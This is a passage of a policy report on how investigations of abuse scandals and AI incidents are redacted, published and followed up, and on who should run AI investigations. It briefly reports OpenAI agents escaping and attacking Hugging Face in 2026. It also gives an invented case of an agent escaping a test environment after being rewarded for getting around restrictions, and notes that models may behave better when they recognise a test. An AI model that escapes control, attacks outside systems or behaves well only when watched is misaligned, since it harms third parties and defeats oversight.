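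Readers could not tell from this what Altman had done. Conduct can justify firing a chief executive without requiring it, so the summary is compatible with the lawyers finding either that Altman had misled the directors or that he had not. OpenAI wrote that the old board's public statement, which included the accusation about candour, had accurately given the board's reasons. But OpenAI did not say whether the lawyers thought the accusation was true.

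OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) reported that the lawyers had submitted a report, which OpenAI had chosen not to publish. OpenAI had written only that WilmerHale "briefed" the committee. In an April 2026 interview, The Verge's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman's 'unconstrained' relationship with the truth*, Farrow, who had investigated Altman for *The New Yorker* with Andrew Marantz, said they had confirmed that the lawyers gave their findings only orally. His account fits OpenAI's wording, so there is probably no full report to publish, although notes from the briefings may survive.

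The lack of a document has already caused a dispute inside the company. Altman told the journalists he believed that everyone who joined the board afterwards had received the briefing. A person with direct knowledge called this a lie, while Farrow allowed that Altman might have been misinformed. A written report with a list of recipients could have settled the matter.

Lawyers can have a good reason to give private legal advice orally, because people who sue the company may be able to obtain a written report. But OpenAI cited this review when it told the public that its board had full confidence in Altman, and a company that uses a review this way should let people see the grounds for its conclusions.

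Michigan State also benefited publicly from a review that nobody could read. It had presented Patrick Fitzgerald's work as a review of the Nassar case while he prepared its legal defence. In a December 2017 letter, Fitzgerald told the state's attorney general that there was no investigative report, and that the evidence would show that no university official had believed Nassar was an abuser before the newspaper stories of 2016. Survivors later told Forsyth's team that employees had heard complaints at the time. Fitzgerald's claim could still be true, since those employees may not have believed the complaints, but someone who read only his letter would not have learned of them.

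### The two Cologne reports

The Catholic Archdiocese of Cologne engaged the Munich law firm Westpfahl Spilker Wastl to examine personnel files from 1975 onwards and find out why abuse had gone unpunished, but then withheld the written report. In February 2020 the archbishop, Cardinal Rainer Maria Woelki, promised to publish the results within a month and to name those whose decisions might have contributed to abuse. "Perhaps even I will be criticised," he said, according to The Irish Times' *Row over unpublished report on Cologne clerical sex abuse cover-up*. He cancelled the March press conference two days before it was due to take place.

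Lawyers advising the archdiocese had found "methodological deficiencies" in the report, according to Catholic News Agency (2021). In October, Woelki told a meeting of survivors that the report contained "inadmissible prejudices" and was not "legally watertight", The Independent reported. Matthias Jahn, a criminal law scholar whose opinion the archdiocese had commissioned, said it would not stand up in court. The archdiocese had some reason to worry, because officials the report criticised could sue.

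The firm rejected the criticism and offered to publish the report on its own website, according to Johannes Ludwig, who later inspected the report. The offer weakens the archdiocese's case, since the firm was apparently willing to bear at least some of the legal risk. The archdiocese also withheld a separate 14-page opinion on how officials had handled one priest. Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger (2020) reported that the firm had delivered this opinion in August 2019.

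The archdiocese hired Björn Gercke, a Cologne criminal lawyer, to write a replacement. Gercke publicly criticised the first report for assigning blame in strong words without evidence, so he had a stake in how the two reports compared. The archdiocese said that its survivors' advisory board had also expressly wanted to start again. One of the board's spokesmen, Patrick Bauer, withdrew his support after two days and eventually left. According to Stadtrevue's *Schuld ohne Sühne* (2021), he had come to believe that the archdiocese had commissioned the new report well before it consulted the survivors, and had consulted them only to get their approval.

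The archdiocese then offered to show eight journalists the first report if they signed an agreement to keep "absolute silence" about its contents. All eight refused and walked out. Gercke had told the archdiocese's own newspaper, Kirchenzeitung (2020), that he understood from colleagues that inspection would probably require confidentiality agreements. A journalist bound by such an agreement cannot tell the public what the report says, and might later struggle to show that a story came from another source.

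Gercke's 800-page report, which covered 236 case files, appeared on schedule on 18 March 2021. It cleared Woelki of neglecting his duties but faulted other senior churchmen (Pongratz-Lippitt, 2021, *Woelki cleared in Cologne abuse report*). Woelki suspended two of his officials and told reporters there had been "no alternative" to a second report, according to the Catholic Herald. Given these consequences, it would be wrong to dismiss Gercke's work as a whitewash. However, Woelki had withheld one report and commissioned another that cleared him, and at that point the public could not compare the two. Before Gercke published, a Berlin-based panel had already warned that outsiders saw a cover-up and that survivors felt "instrumentalized" (statement carried in DW's *Cologne Catholic sex abuse probe seen as cover-up*).

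Lawyers soon disputed the replacement's legal soundness too. Scheinfeld (2021), writing for a group of critics in *Stellungnahme der Kritiker des Gercke-Gutachtens*, said it did not mention that Germany's highest criminal court had held a kiosk owner responsible in a case bearing on an employer's duty to prevent crimes. The critics thought the court's reasoning could apply to priests' superiors. Experts can disagree about such questions in good faith, so "not legally sound" is a poor test for publication, and few reports that blame powerful people would pass it.

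Woelki's own conduct came into question again in May 2026, after a newspaper article about an interim report by Cologne's independent commission on abuse. Schüller writes that Gercke had already examined the case in question. A revised version of the commission's report is on the archdiocese's website.

The neighbouring diocese of Aachen had hired the same Munich firm for a report of the same design, but made the lawyers solely responsible for publishing it. The diocese's spokesman knew of no formal objections, according to *Ein infames Spiel* (2020). Westpfahl Spilker Wastl's *Gutachten Bistum Aachen* is now on the diocese's website. Survivors praised Aachen's bishop and demanded Woelki's resignation, according to The Irish Times' *Catholic church in Germany under pressure on abuse reports*. The two reports concerned different officials, so one may have carried greater legal risks, but Aachen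 shows that the firm's basic method did not in itself prevent publication.

Cologne could have published the first report alongside Jahn's criticism, redacted the names of officials with serious legal claims, and still commissioned Gercke. Readers would then have had both versions. A report published in full can still be wrong, as Penn State found with Louis Freeh's, but Freeh's critics could challenge his inferences because they had his text and footnotes. The US Olympic Committee agreed in advance that the public would receive Ropes & Gray's full report.

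### Good reasons to withhold text

Victims' privacy is the strongest reason to withhold parts of a report. Removing a name may not be enough, since a parish, a year and a child's age can identify someone in a small town. Investigators should show victims the passages about them and ask what to leave out. The Munich firm limited its Cologne report to 15 anonymised examples to avoid traumatising victims again. An organisation should not be able to cite victims' privacy to hide its own decisions, especially when the victims want the report published.

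Pending criminal trials also justify some secrecy, because publicity can influence jurors and witnesses. Forsyth published only an outline for this reason. That risk is temporary, so anything withheld should have a release date tied to the verdict or the end of the case. Civil lawsuits are a weaker reason for secrecy, because a company that is always facing one could keep a report secret for years.

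Trade secrets are harder to handle because the secret may be the cause of the failure. Suppose an unusual training method taught a model to attack other systems. Publishing the method could help competitors, but omitting it could leave the failure unexplained. The investigator can often describe the type of method and its effect without giving enough detail to copy it. A regulator or a second group of experts can read the full passage in confidence and state publicly whether it supports the conclusion.

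Details that would help attackers can usually be published after a delay. Security researchers commonly give a software maker about 90 days to repair a flaw before they publish it. Flaws in AI models may take longer to repair, since a company may have to retrain the model, and it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. The parts of a report that describe such flaws may need to stay private for much longer, with a fixed date for reconsidering whether to publish them.

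### Who should rule on removals

A company knows its own secrets best and may see dangers in publishing them that outsiders would miss, but it also knows which passages are embarrassing. If it has a veto, as OpenAI did over non-public information in the METR investigation, readers must trust it not to hide those passages and must rely on whatever the investigators are allowed to disclose about what was removed.

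Giving the investigator the final word removes that conflict of interest, and the investigator is well placed to judge which details a conclusion needs. But they could misjudge how useful a passage would be to an attacker, and might favour publishing material that makes the findings more dramatic. In a consent-based investigation, a company that expects to lose every argument about publication will also hand over less information, so a more open report might rest on worse evidence.

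A neutral arbiter, such as a retired judge with a technical adviser, is better than either. The company would have to justify each removal, the investigator could object, and the arbiter would rule on the passages in dispute. In the dispute over privilege at Michigan State, the judge let most of the university's claims stand, which is some evidence that this process can be fair to the organisation. The university also handed over far more documents before he began his review than he ordered it to release, so the prospect of review may have led to more disclosure than the review itself.

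Arbiters may be too cautious, because people will blame them for a harmful disclosure but rarely for a needless redaction, and the company could drag out the arbitration. The terms should therefore name the arbiter before the investigation starts, require the company to prove likely harm, and set a deadline after which any text without a ruling is published. It would be sensible to exempt text that could cause serious physical harm or a major cyberattack from automatic publication, provided that the arbiter must still rule on it promptly. The company should not choose the arbiter alone, for the same reasons that it should not choose the investigator alone.

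### A worked redaction log

A redaction log is a public list of removals that tells readers what kind of matter is missing and whether it affects a conclusion. Consider an invented case in which an agent escapes from a company's test environment and copies files from a supplier. The investigator reaches three conclusions:

- **A:** The agent escaped without instructions to do so.
- **B:** Training had rewarded it for getting around restrictions.
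- **C:** A manager had known about the weakness for three weeks.

The company asks for five removals.

| Section | Text at issue | Reason given | Effect on conclusions | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | Names of two supplier employees | Privacy | None | Removed permanently |
| 3.4 | Eleven lines of commands | Would help attackers | None; the published logs support A | Removed for 90 days |
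| 4.2 | One page on training | Trade secret | Serious; this is the main evidence for B | Removed; a regulator has the page; review in one year |
| 5.3 | One email to the manager | Confidential business information | Serious; this is the only written evidence for C | Request refused; email published |
| 5.6 | Four sentences of testimony | Pending criminal trial | Slight; C does not depend on them | Removed until the trial ends |

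Readers can see from this log that the published evidence supports A and C, but they have to take B partly on trust. They can also see that the company tried to remove the email about the manager. The investigator should fill in the column on conclusions, because the company has an interest in describing every removal as harmless.

American government agencies produce similar lists in freedom-of-information lawsuits. Since *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973), courts have required them to itemise the documents they withhold and justify each omission. The agencies give the legal reason for withholding something but need not explain how the missing material would affect a reader's conclusions, which matters more in an investigation.

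A detailed log of what was removed from the report could reveal a secret, so some entries will have to be vague. An entry such as "one page of technical information" is still useful if the investigator adds which finding depends on it. A company could also hide one important removal among hundreds of trivial ones. The investigator can prevent this by listing the removals with the most serious effects first.

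## Follow-through: what happens to the recommendations

Nobody has to act on a report just because it is public. Proper follow-through has four parts:

1. A formal response, in which the organisation states which recommendations it accepts and when it will carry them out.
2. Action, such as a new rule, a new post or a new piece of equipment.
3. Outside verification that the organisation really took the action.
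4. Evidence that the action worked.

Suppose an investigator recommends that an AI company alert a human whenever a test agent reaches the open internet. The company could accept this in a day and install an alarm within a month. Someone from outside would then have to confirm that the alarm covers every test. They would also need to test it by letting an agent try to reach the internet and seeing whether staff respond in time.

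Organisations often only announce the action, because the last two parts cost money and may produce bad news. OpenAI kept its planned remedies out of the 2026 investigation, so the outside investigators could not say whether those remedies would prevent another attack.

### Penn State's outside monitor

Louis Freeh's 2012 report on Penn State contained 119 recommendations. Within weeks the university signed an Athletics Integrity Agreement with the NCAA and the Big Ten, Penn State's regional league. Penn State announced that the agreement included the adoption of Freeh's recommendations, a new athletics integrity officer, a training programme and an outside monitor. Education Week (2012) reported that the NCAA chose George Mitchell, a former US senator, as monitor for a five-year term at Penn State's expense. Because the NCAA chose him, the university could not replace him with someone more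 lenient.

Mitchell published a report every quarter. He confirmed early on that Penn State had met a four-month deadline for the first set of measures, according to the Associated Press (2013). About 1,800 people had completed the required certification. Mitchell also reported that one trustee, Anthony Lubrano, had refused to sign because he opposed the NCAA's penalties. Onward State (2013) reported that by September 2013 the university had completed 83 of the 119 recommendations and was working on 32 more, and that Mitchell expected it to finish by the end of the year.

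A year later Mitchell found that Penn State had "substantially met its obligations", and advised the NCAA to lift the ban on postseason games and restore the lost scholarships early. The NCAA agreed. The university had a strong reason to cooperate, since a good report from Mitchell could shorten its punishment.

Mitchell could easily check whether Penn State had hired an officer or adopted a code of conduct, but it was harder to tell whether the changes had worked. Onward State's *Mitchell Report Breakdown* (2014) noted that the university had reported 23 violations of NCAA rules by its own staff and athletes in 2013–14, more than in earlier years. Mitchell took this as a sign of stronger compliance. He may have been right, because a department that looks harder will find more violations. But he could also have presented a fall in violations as progress, so the figure is weak evidence. Most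 NCAA rules also concern matters such as recruiting and have little to do with protecting children.

Mitchell stepped down in February 2015. Charles Scheeler, his principal assistant and a colleague at his law firm, took over and recommended ending the monitoring that December, two years early. In his last report, Scheeler described "increased tension, and a mutual lack of trust" between the head football coach and the staff who enforced the rules. The coach, James Franklin, called it healthy dialogue. The tension was worrying because Freeh had blamed the university's reverence for football, but the monitoring still ended.

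### The Southern Baptist database

In June 2022, after the Guidepost report, a Southern Baptist task force proposed a public website called Ministry Check to list abusive pastors, church employees and volunteers. Most of its other proposals were voluntary, and some survivors were sceptical from the start, Christianity Today (2022) reported. Delegates to the denomination's annual meeting voted overwhelmingly for Ministry Check.

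The website went up in 2023 with no names on it. In February 2024 the volunteer task force said the work was too much for its members and announced a new independent nonprofit to run the database. Smietana (2024) reported that the task force still needed money for the nonprofit. Christianity Today reported that in June the task force admitted it had "made less progress than we desired" and cited a lack of funding and concerns about insurance.

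By February 2025 the database was on hold. Jeff Iorg, president of the denomination's Executive Committee, told reporters it was "not a focus". According to Smietana (2025), the Committee's main concern was recovering $3 million in legal fees related to the abuse crisis. A few weeks later Iorg blamed legal hurdles for the delay and said the denomination would teach churches to use existing resources instead (Baptist Standard, *Iorg says abuser database delayed by legal hurdles*, 2025).

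Ministry Check carried a real legal risk because it was to include ministers who were "credibly accused" as well as those with convictions. Somebody would have had to decide which accusations were credible and perhaps defend that decision in court. But the denomination could have begun with convicted offenders, whose names are already in court records. It had also published its officials' private list of accused ministers, so it was able to publish names.

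Survivors eventually built their own database, which covers Protestant churches generally. It relies on news stories and other public information, and every entry carries a notice that an accusation is not proof of guilt, according to *Survivors Just Built the First National Database of Accused Protestant Abusers*. *Church Abuse Survivors Launch Protestant Database* notes that the denomination never added any names to Ministry Check. The survivors' site serves some of the same purpose, but it cannot list ministers whose cases are known only to church officials.

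### England's twenty recommendations

The English child abuse inquiry, IICSA, published its final 20 recommendations on 20 October 2022 and asked for a response within six months. In UK Parliament's *Update on the Government's response to the Independent Inquiry* (2023), the government announced a "slight delay", and it then missed the deadline by about a month.

In the foreword to the Home Office's *Government Response to the Final Report of the Independent Inquiry* (2023), the home secretary wrote that the government had "accepted the need to act" on all but one of the recommendations. Law & Religion UK's *Government response to IICSA's Final Report* pointed out that accepting the need to act on a recommendation is not the same as accepting it in full. The response was more definite about a national scheme to compensate survivors, which it called a "landmark commitment". That commitment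 did not bind the next government, which dropped the scheme two years later, citing the difficulty of defining its scope and the state of the public finances.

Alexis Jay, who had chaired the inquiry, told MPs in January 2025 that the government's 2023 response was "insubstantial" and committed it to nothing (Home Affairs Committee, *Implementation of Independent Inquiry into Child Sexual Abuse*, 2025). She said she had suggested a small group to monitor progress, and nobody replied. After she and her former panel members criticised the response in *The Times*, by her account, a government adviser arranged a call, supposedly to discuss next steps, and demanded to know why she had written to the newspaper. By then the inquiry had closed, so she had no staff and no formal role.

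Officials told Jay that five or six departments had to agree before much could happen. The Home Office had to coordinate the response, but it was responsible for only four of the recommendations. Some of the resistance was political. For example, Jay heard that the education department expected teachers to oppose a legal duty to report abuse.

IICSA had better results while it was still open. It wrote to each organisation three, six and nine months after an interim report to ask what had happened, and published the letters. John O'Brien, the inquiry's secretary, told the MPs that over 80% of those earlier recommendations had been implemented, and he thought the letters were part of the reason. IICSA had made 80 recommendations by February 2022, according to its *New responses to recommendations published by Inquiry* (2022).

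O'Brien's explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't test it fairly. Many of the final recommendations needed new laws and agreement between departments, whereas the inquiry could direct an earlier one to a single council or church. The 80% figure is also the inquiry's own and probably depends heavily on organisations' written replies. IICSA repeated six of the earlier recommendations in its final report because the responses to them were so poor.

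Three years after the final report, the government had not fully implemented any of the 20, according to Church Times' *IICSA recommendations 'largely unimplemented' three years on, says panel member* (2025). The first substantial change in the law came on 29 April 2026, when the Crime and Policing Act received royal assent. UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) sets out what it does in response to IICSA:

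- People who work with children in England must report sexual abuse if they witness it, or if a child or an abuser tells them about it.
- Anyone who tries to stop such a report can go to prison for up to seven years.
- Employers can check whether supervised staff and volunteers are on the list of people barred from working with children.
- Survivors no longer have only three years in which to sue, and a defendant who says a fair trial is impossible has to prove it.

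The Act also makes grooming a reason for a longer sentence, but that proposal came from one of IICSA's earlier reports. The measures listed above correspond to three of the final 20 recommendations, and the most important of them is weaker than the inquiry wanted. IICSA recommended making it a crime to ignore a disclosure of abuse. Under the Act, someone who fails to report may lose the right to work with children but will not face prosecution. The government argued that the threat of prosecution would frighten off volunteers, which is a fair concern. A minister said in June that the duty to report would begin at least twelve months after royal assent (Parallel Parliament's *Offences against Children* (2026)), which means the end of April 2027 at the earliest.

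Other recommendations are further behind. The UK government's *Establishing a Child Protection Authority in England* (2026), published in July, promises to legislate for the authority "when parliamentary time allows". IICSA also wanted staff in children's homes to register with a professional body. The UK government's *Tackling child sexual abuse* (2025) promises only to keep studying whether registration is the right approach, as part of a programme that runs to 2028/29. IICSA had also asked for a ban on painful restraint of children in custody, but the same document defends such restraint as a last resort.

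The Maggie Oliver Foundation, a charity founded by a former detective, has taken the government to court over the delay. It argues that ministers' repeated assurances created a legal expectation that they would act. The High Court heard the case on 10 and 11 November 2026, according to Local Government Lawyer's *High Court considers legal challenge to government "failure" to implement recommendations*. If the charity wins on that point, governments may have to be more careful about what they promise, and may also promise less.

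Britain still has no independent body that checks whether governments carry out what inquiries recommend. MHCLG, the ministry for housing and local government, conceded in an undated letter that such monitoring was "currently insufficient". The government's online record of inquiry recommendations is a useful start, but it covers only those made since 2024, so it omits IICSA's.

### Australia's annual reports

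Australia's Royal Commission into Institutional Responses to Child Sexual Abuse made 409 recommendations, 189 of them in its final report of December 2017, according to *Final Report released*. It recommended that governments and major institutions publish progress reports every year for five years, and that the federal government hold a review after ten years to examine whether the changes had protected children. That review is due around the end of 2027.

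Governments largely kept to the timetable. Dreyfus and Rishworth (2022), in *Progress report on implementation of Royal Commission into Institutional Responses*, announced the federal government's fifth annual report in December 2022. The Victorian Government tabled its fifth the following May. Its basic commitments had not changed. It had set aside 24 recommendations for further consideration and only noted 92 that it considered the responsibility of others. Readers could at least see which recommendations Victoria did not intend to carry out itself.

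South Australia has continued reporting past the five years. A 2017 law also requires it to report every year on 260 recommendations from a separate state inquiry, 256 of which it accepted (South Australian government (2024)). Its latest table on the national commission lists a lead agency, a response and a progress rating for each recommendation, so readers know which department to ask.

The ratings are less useful. One recommendation is that all institutions should uphold the rights of the child and act in the child's best interests. The South Australian government's *Royal Commission into Institutional Responses to Child Sexual Abuse* (2025) lists the response as "Accepted in principle" and the progress as "Complete". Unlike passing a law or training staff, upholding children's rights is never finished, so the rating presumably means that officials had done what they planned to do.

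Governments write annual reports of this kind about their own work. Western Australia's Commissioner for Children and Young People paid the consulting firm KPMG for an outside check, but this was a rapid review, not continuous monitoring.

Australia put more pressure on institutions over compensation. The national redress scheme that the commission recommended in 2015 opened in July 2018. Institutions named in the inquiry had until 30 June 2020 to commit to joining. The next day the federal government published the names of six that had not, and said they would be ineligible for federal funding. One of the six, the Jehovah's Witnesses, agreed to join in 2021.

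### American Olympic sport after Nassar

American sports officials left their posts soon after the scandal became national news. The whole board of USA Gymnastics resigned in January 2018 under pressure from the US Olympic Committee, and the Committee's chief executive left the next month. The settlements took longer. Michigan State agreed to pay survivors $500 million in 2018. USA Gymnastics, the Olympic Committee and their insurers agreed to pay $380 million in 2021, and the Justice Department agreed to pay $138.7 million in 2024 for the FBI's failures.

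These payments total just over $1 billion. They compensated survivors and gave every other sports body a reason to worry, but a settlement does not show that an organisation has become safer. Dismissals don't show it either, since a new chief executive may inherit the same complaints system.

Congress tried to change the system with the Empowering Olympic, Paralympic, and Amateur Athletes Act of October 2020. The law requires the Olympic Committee to pay $20 million a year to the US Center for SafeSport, whose work includes auditing each sport's governing body. The Committee therefore cannot punish SafeSport by cutting its budget. The law also lets Congress dissolve the Committee's board.

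The law also set up a commission to examine the whole Olympic system. In March 2024 it reported that SafeSport had lost the trust of many athletes, and recommended that Congress fund the centre directly so that it would no longer depend on money from the organisations it polices. In April 2025 SafeSport's board removed its chief executive, after news that the centre had employed as an investigator a former police officer who was later charged with rape. Creating SafeSport had been one of the main remedies for the Nassar scandal, and seven years later it needed reform itself. Congress would have had less evidence of this without the commission.

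### What the counts leave out

The table gives the available figures. A dash means that there is no reliable overall figure.

| Source of recommendations | Made | Accepted | Completed | Independently checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeh at Penn State | 119 | 119, by agreement with the NCAA | 83 by September 2013; later total — | Yes, by Mitchell and then Scheeler |
| Southern Baptist database | 1 | Yes, by delegates' vote | No | Only by journalists and survivors |
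| IICSA's final report | 20 | "Need to act" on 19 | 3 at least partly enacted by late 2026 | No standing monitor |
| Australia's Royal Commission | 409 | — | — | Mostly self-reported |
| Daniels at USA Gymnastics | 70 | — | — | — |

Australia has no simple total of recommendations implemented, partly because several governments received the same ones. One state may have completed a reform that another has barely started.

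Counting completed recommendations also rewards organisations for doing the easy ones first. A company that carries out nine minor recommendations and ignores the one that would have prevented the accident can truthfully claim to have carried out 90% of them. IICSA in England is an example. Jay told MPs that its three most important recommendations were the duty to report, the compensation scheme and the child protection authority. By late 2026 Parliament had passed a weaker version of the first that was not yet in force, the government had dropped the second, and the third was waiting for legislation. The government could still list dozens of smaller actions.

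The count should therefore be weighted by importance rather than abandoned. Before the organisation responds, an investigator can mark the few recommendations that matter most and define what would count as completing each one. The organisation should then have to report on those first. Without any count, the Southern Baptists could have pointed to their training materials and website and given the impression that reform was well under way.

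A recommendation may be carried out and still have no effect, so someone has to measure the results, which is difficult in abuse cases. If England's reporting duty works, the police should receive more reports, at least at first. In its 2023 response, the Home Office treated yearly increases in recorded offences as a goal. But reports would also rise if more children were being abused. To distinguish better reporting from more abuse, the government needs a survey that asks people about abuse, including abuse they never reported. Official statisticians plan to publish a national estimate in the second half of 2027, if they get the funding. That is close to the earliest date the duty could start, so the estimate could provide a useful baseline.

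AI companies have an advantage here because engineers can often test a repair directly. They can put an agent back into the situation in which it misbehaved, vary the details, and count how often it misbehaves again. The outside test of OpenAI's monitoring system in October was closer to this kind of test than to a checklist. The main difficulty is that a model may recognise the test and behave better than it would in ordinary use, so a good result needs support from records of its normal work.

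### Who should check the work

The investigator knows what each recommendation was for and can spot a response that meets the wording but misses the purpose, so they seem the natural person to monitor the recommendations. However, they would be judging the success of their own recommendations, and may be slow to admit that one of them was a bad idea. They could also soften the original report in the hope of being paid to do the monitoring.

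Penn State avoided the first problem by having Mitchell check its progress on Freeh's recommendations, but some conflicts of interest remained. Mitchell's successor, Scheeler, came from Mitchell's own firm and was unlikely to conclude that the earlier reports had been too generous. A paid monitor can also profit from finding that the work is unfinished, though Scheeler recommended ending his own job.

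It would be better to divide the work. The investigator would write a test for each recommendation while the evidence is fresh, a different person, the monitor, would apply the tests, and the investigator would have the right to comment publicly on the results after a year or so. Jay and her panel had to make their comments in a letter to a newspaper. The monitor should also be free to report that a recommendation has failed or become pointless, because otherwise an organisation could spend years completing something that does no good.

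### Owners, deadlines and penalties

Penn State was the only one of these organisations with a named officer in charge of reform, fixed deadlines and a penalty that depended on progress. It also has the best record of completed work. The NCAA's sanctions were already in force, so enforcement did not depend on anyone being willing to impose new ones, and Mitchell only had to advise whether to relax them. But the pressure also made reform part of a bitter argument over whether the sanctions were fair, as Lubrano's refusal to sign showed.

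The Southern Baptists left the database to volunteers and set no binding date for publishing the first name, and the Executive Committee faced no penalty when it put the project aside. In England, the inquiry set a deadline for the government to respond but could not set one for it to act, and no single minister controlled all the departments involved. Australian governments had named agencies and annual deadlines, but usually no penalty beyond embarrassment. When they added a penalty in the redress scheme, at least one prominent institution changed its mind.

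These cases do not prove that penalties cause reform. Penn State could carry out most of Freeh's recommendations on its own authority, while IICSA called for new laws and a great deal of public money. A strict deadline would not have reduced the cost of the compensation scheme. But the Southern Baptist database was also a fairly small project within one denomination's control, and it failed. This suggests that Penn State did not succeed only because its tasks were easier.

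A penalty can also be too severe to use. The US Olympic Committee began proceedings in November 2018 to strip USA Gymnastics of its status as the sport's governing body. USA Gymnastics filed for bankruptcy the next month, which halted the process, and it kept its status. Even without the bankruptcy, the Committee had reason to hesitate, because stripping that status would have left thousands of gymnasts without a national organisation. Congress's power to dissolve the Committee's own board has the same weakness. Smaller penalties that take effect automatically when a deadline passes are more credible, and an organisation that misses one deadline still has time to finish the work before the next.

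## Company consent or legal powers: who should run AI investigations

Penn State carried out most of its reforms because an outside body could insist on them. Someone must also be able to insist on disclosure at the start of an inquiry, when the organisation decides what to hand over. There are three main ways to investigate an AI incident: the company can invite outsiders, as OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research; the law can require the company to hire an auditor; or a public body can investigate on its own authority.

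| Who investigates | What they can obtain | What they cannot obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders invited by the company | Whatever the company agrees to share, often quickly and with its engineers' help | Anything outside the agreement, or anything at all once the company stops cooperating |
| An auditor required by law but hired by the company | The records needed to check the company against a standard, year after year | Sworn testimony, other companies' records, and answers to questions the standard does not cover |
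| A public body with compulsory powers | Documents, testimony and entry, from the company and from others involved | Records that nobody kept, most legal advice, and the goodwill of staff who fear punishment |

Required audits are a compromise between company consent and legal powers. The company cannot refuse one, and the state does not need its own experts, but the company still chooses and pays the auditor. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work there. It approved the accounts, and Enron collapsed the next year. In 2002, Congress barred auditors from selling many other services to companies they audit and set up a public board to inspect audit firms. Accounting needed this public oversight even though it was a mature profession with detailed standards, and AI auditing is less mature and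 lacks such standards.

Audits also happen on a schedule, so an auditor who visits each December may not learn of a February incident until after the company has retired the model and overwritten the logs.

### The National Transportation Safety Board

The best-known public investigator in the United States is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which began work in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation. Congress later made it fully independent, partly because it often had to examine the department's own regulators. It has about 400 staff and five board members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. No more than three may belong to the same party.

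The law specifies in advance most of the events that trigger an investigation by the board. The board must investigate every civil aircraft accident, and any railway accident that kills someone or causes substantial damage. It doesn't need consent from the airline or the manufacturer. Investigators can enter the site, inspect records, test parts, subpoena witnesses, and go to court if someone refuses.

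The board gets much of its expertise through its party system. It invites organisations whose staff or products were involved in an accident to send technical specialists, who join working groups led by the board's own investigators. After a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines plane in January 2024, the parties included the airline, several unions and Boeing, which had built the plane. Parties help to collect and check facts. They may also propose findings, but the board's staff write the analysis and its members vote on the probable cause. Parties may not send lawyers or representatives of insurers or claimants.

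This arrangement gives the manufacturer a close view of an inquiry into its own product. RAND, a research institute that reviewed the system at the board's request, warned in 1999 about parties' conflicts of interest and advised the board to use more outside experts. The board can punish abuse. After Boeing gave reporters unpublished details of the Alaska Airlines investigation in June 2024, the board cut off the company's access to information from the investigation, barred it from questioning witnesses at the upcoming hearing, and said it would subpoena any records it needed. OpenAI's outside investigators had no comparable way to punish abuse.

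The same case shows that compulsory powers cannot produce records that do not exist. Boeing could find no record of who had removed and refitted the panel at its factory, and the security video had been overwritten. A public complaint by an official with legal powers did get names quickly. Two months after the accident, the board's chair told a Senate committee that Boeing had still not named the 25 people on the relevant crew, and Boeing supplied the names that day.

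By law, nobody may use any part of the board's report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. Claimants can use much of the factual material its investigators gathered, but must prove fault themselves. A company therefore risks less by being frank about causes, and victims can still seek compensation.

The board cannot make anyone follow its recommendations. The Secretary of Transportation must reply within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal. By the board's own count, recipients have acted on more than 80% of its proposals, though some took decades. In 1970, the board first recommended automatic controls to prevent train collisions. Congress did not require them until 2008, after a collision in California killed 25 people, and the railways finished installing them in 2020.

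### The Cyber Safety Review Board

In 2022 the Department of Homeland Security set up a similar body for computer security, the Cyber Safety Review Board, under an order by President Biden. The board had about fifteen part-time members, some from government and some from technology companies. No statute established it, and it had no subpoena power.

The board still produced one very good report. In 2023 hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft key to read the email of senior American officials. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Microsoft had also published an explanation of how the hackers probably got the key, but later told the board that it had no evidence for it. The company corrected the public version in March 2024, after the board had asked about it repeatedly.

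Microsoft cooperated voluntarily, probably in part because the government is a large customer. That pressure varies from company to company. In 2023, the department asked Congress to establish the board in law and give it limited subpoena power, but Congress did not.

Critics also objected that some members worked for companies that competed with those under review or sold security services to them. The board's usual deputy chair was a Google executive, and another member took that role in the Microsoft inquiry. Replacing people case by case deals with the obvious conflicts, but it does not help with the choice of cases. The board never reviewed the 2020 SolarWinds hack, although Biden's order had made that its first task.

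On 20 January 2025, the US Department of Homeland Security dismissed all members of its advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board. This stopped the board's investigation into how Chinese hackers had entered American telephone networks. The government had not revived the board by July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

The two boards differ in too many ways for a comparison of their histories to isolate the effect of a statute. But abolishing the transport board would take an act of Congress, while a memo was enough to end the cyber board.

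### What the law provides in December 2026

Several new laws require AI companies to report serious incidents. Far fewer allow anyone to find out whether a report is true.

| Measure | Status | What companies must provide | Who may investigate an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Safety frameworks, and incident reports within 15 days | No dedicated investigator; the attorney general can sue over violations |
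| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Safety frameworks, and incident reports within 72 hours | No dedicated investigator; the state can seek fines |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar disclosures, plus an annual independent audit from 2028 | No dedicated investigator; auditors check compliance |
| EU AI Act | Commission's powers over general-purpose models began in August 2026 | Reports of serious incidents from providers of the most powerful models | The European Commission, within limits |
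| White House accord | Voluntary | Internal safety teams and outside auditors | Nobody, unless a company agrees |

Under SB 53, incident reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services, which publishes an anonymised summary each year. The office has no duty to visit the company or question anyone. The definition of an incident is also narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer counts only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke deception, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Nobody died or was injured in the attack on Hugging Face, so OpenAI could have argued that the largest known escape by AI agents was not a reportable incident.

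Governor Gavin Newsom has since signed two California laws about auditors, according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026). SB 813 requires a state agency to designate independent organisations to assess new models by January 2028. AB 1405 requires a register of AI auditors by January 2029 and prohibits unregistered firms from selling the audits it covers. A register could help exclude unqualified firms, but neither law provides for incident investigations.

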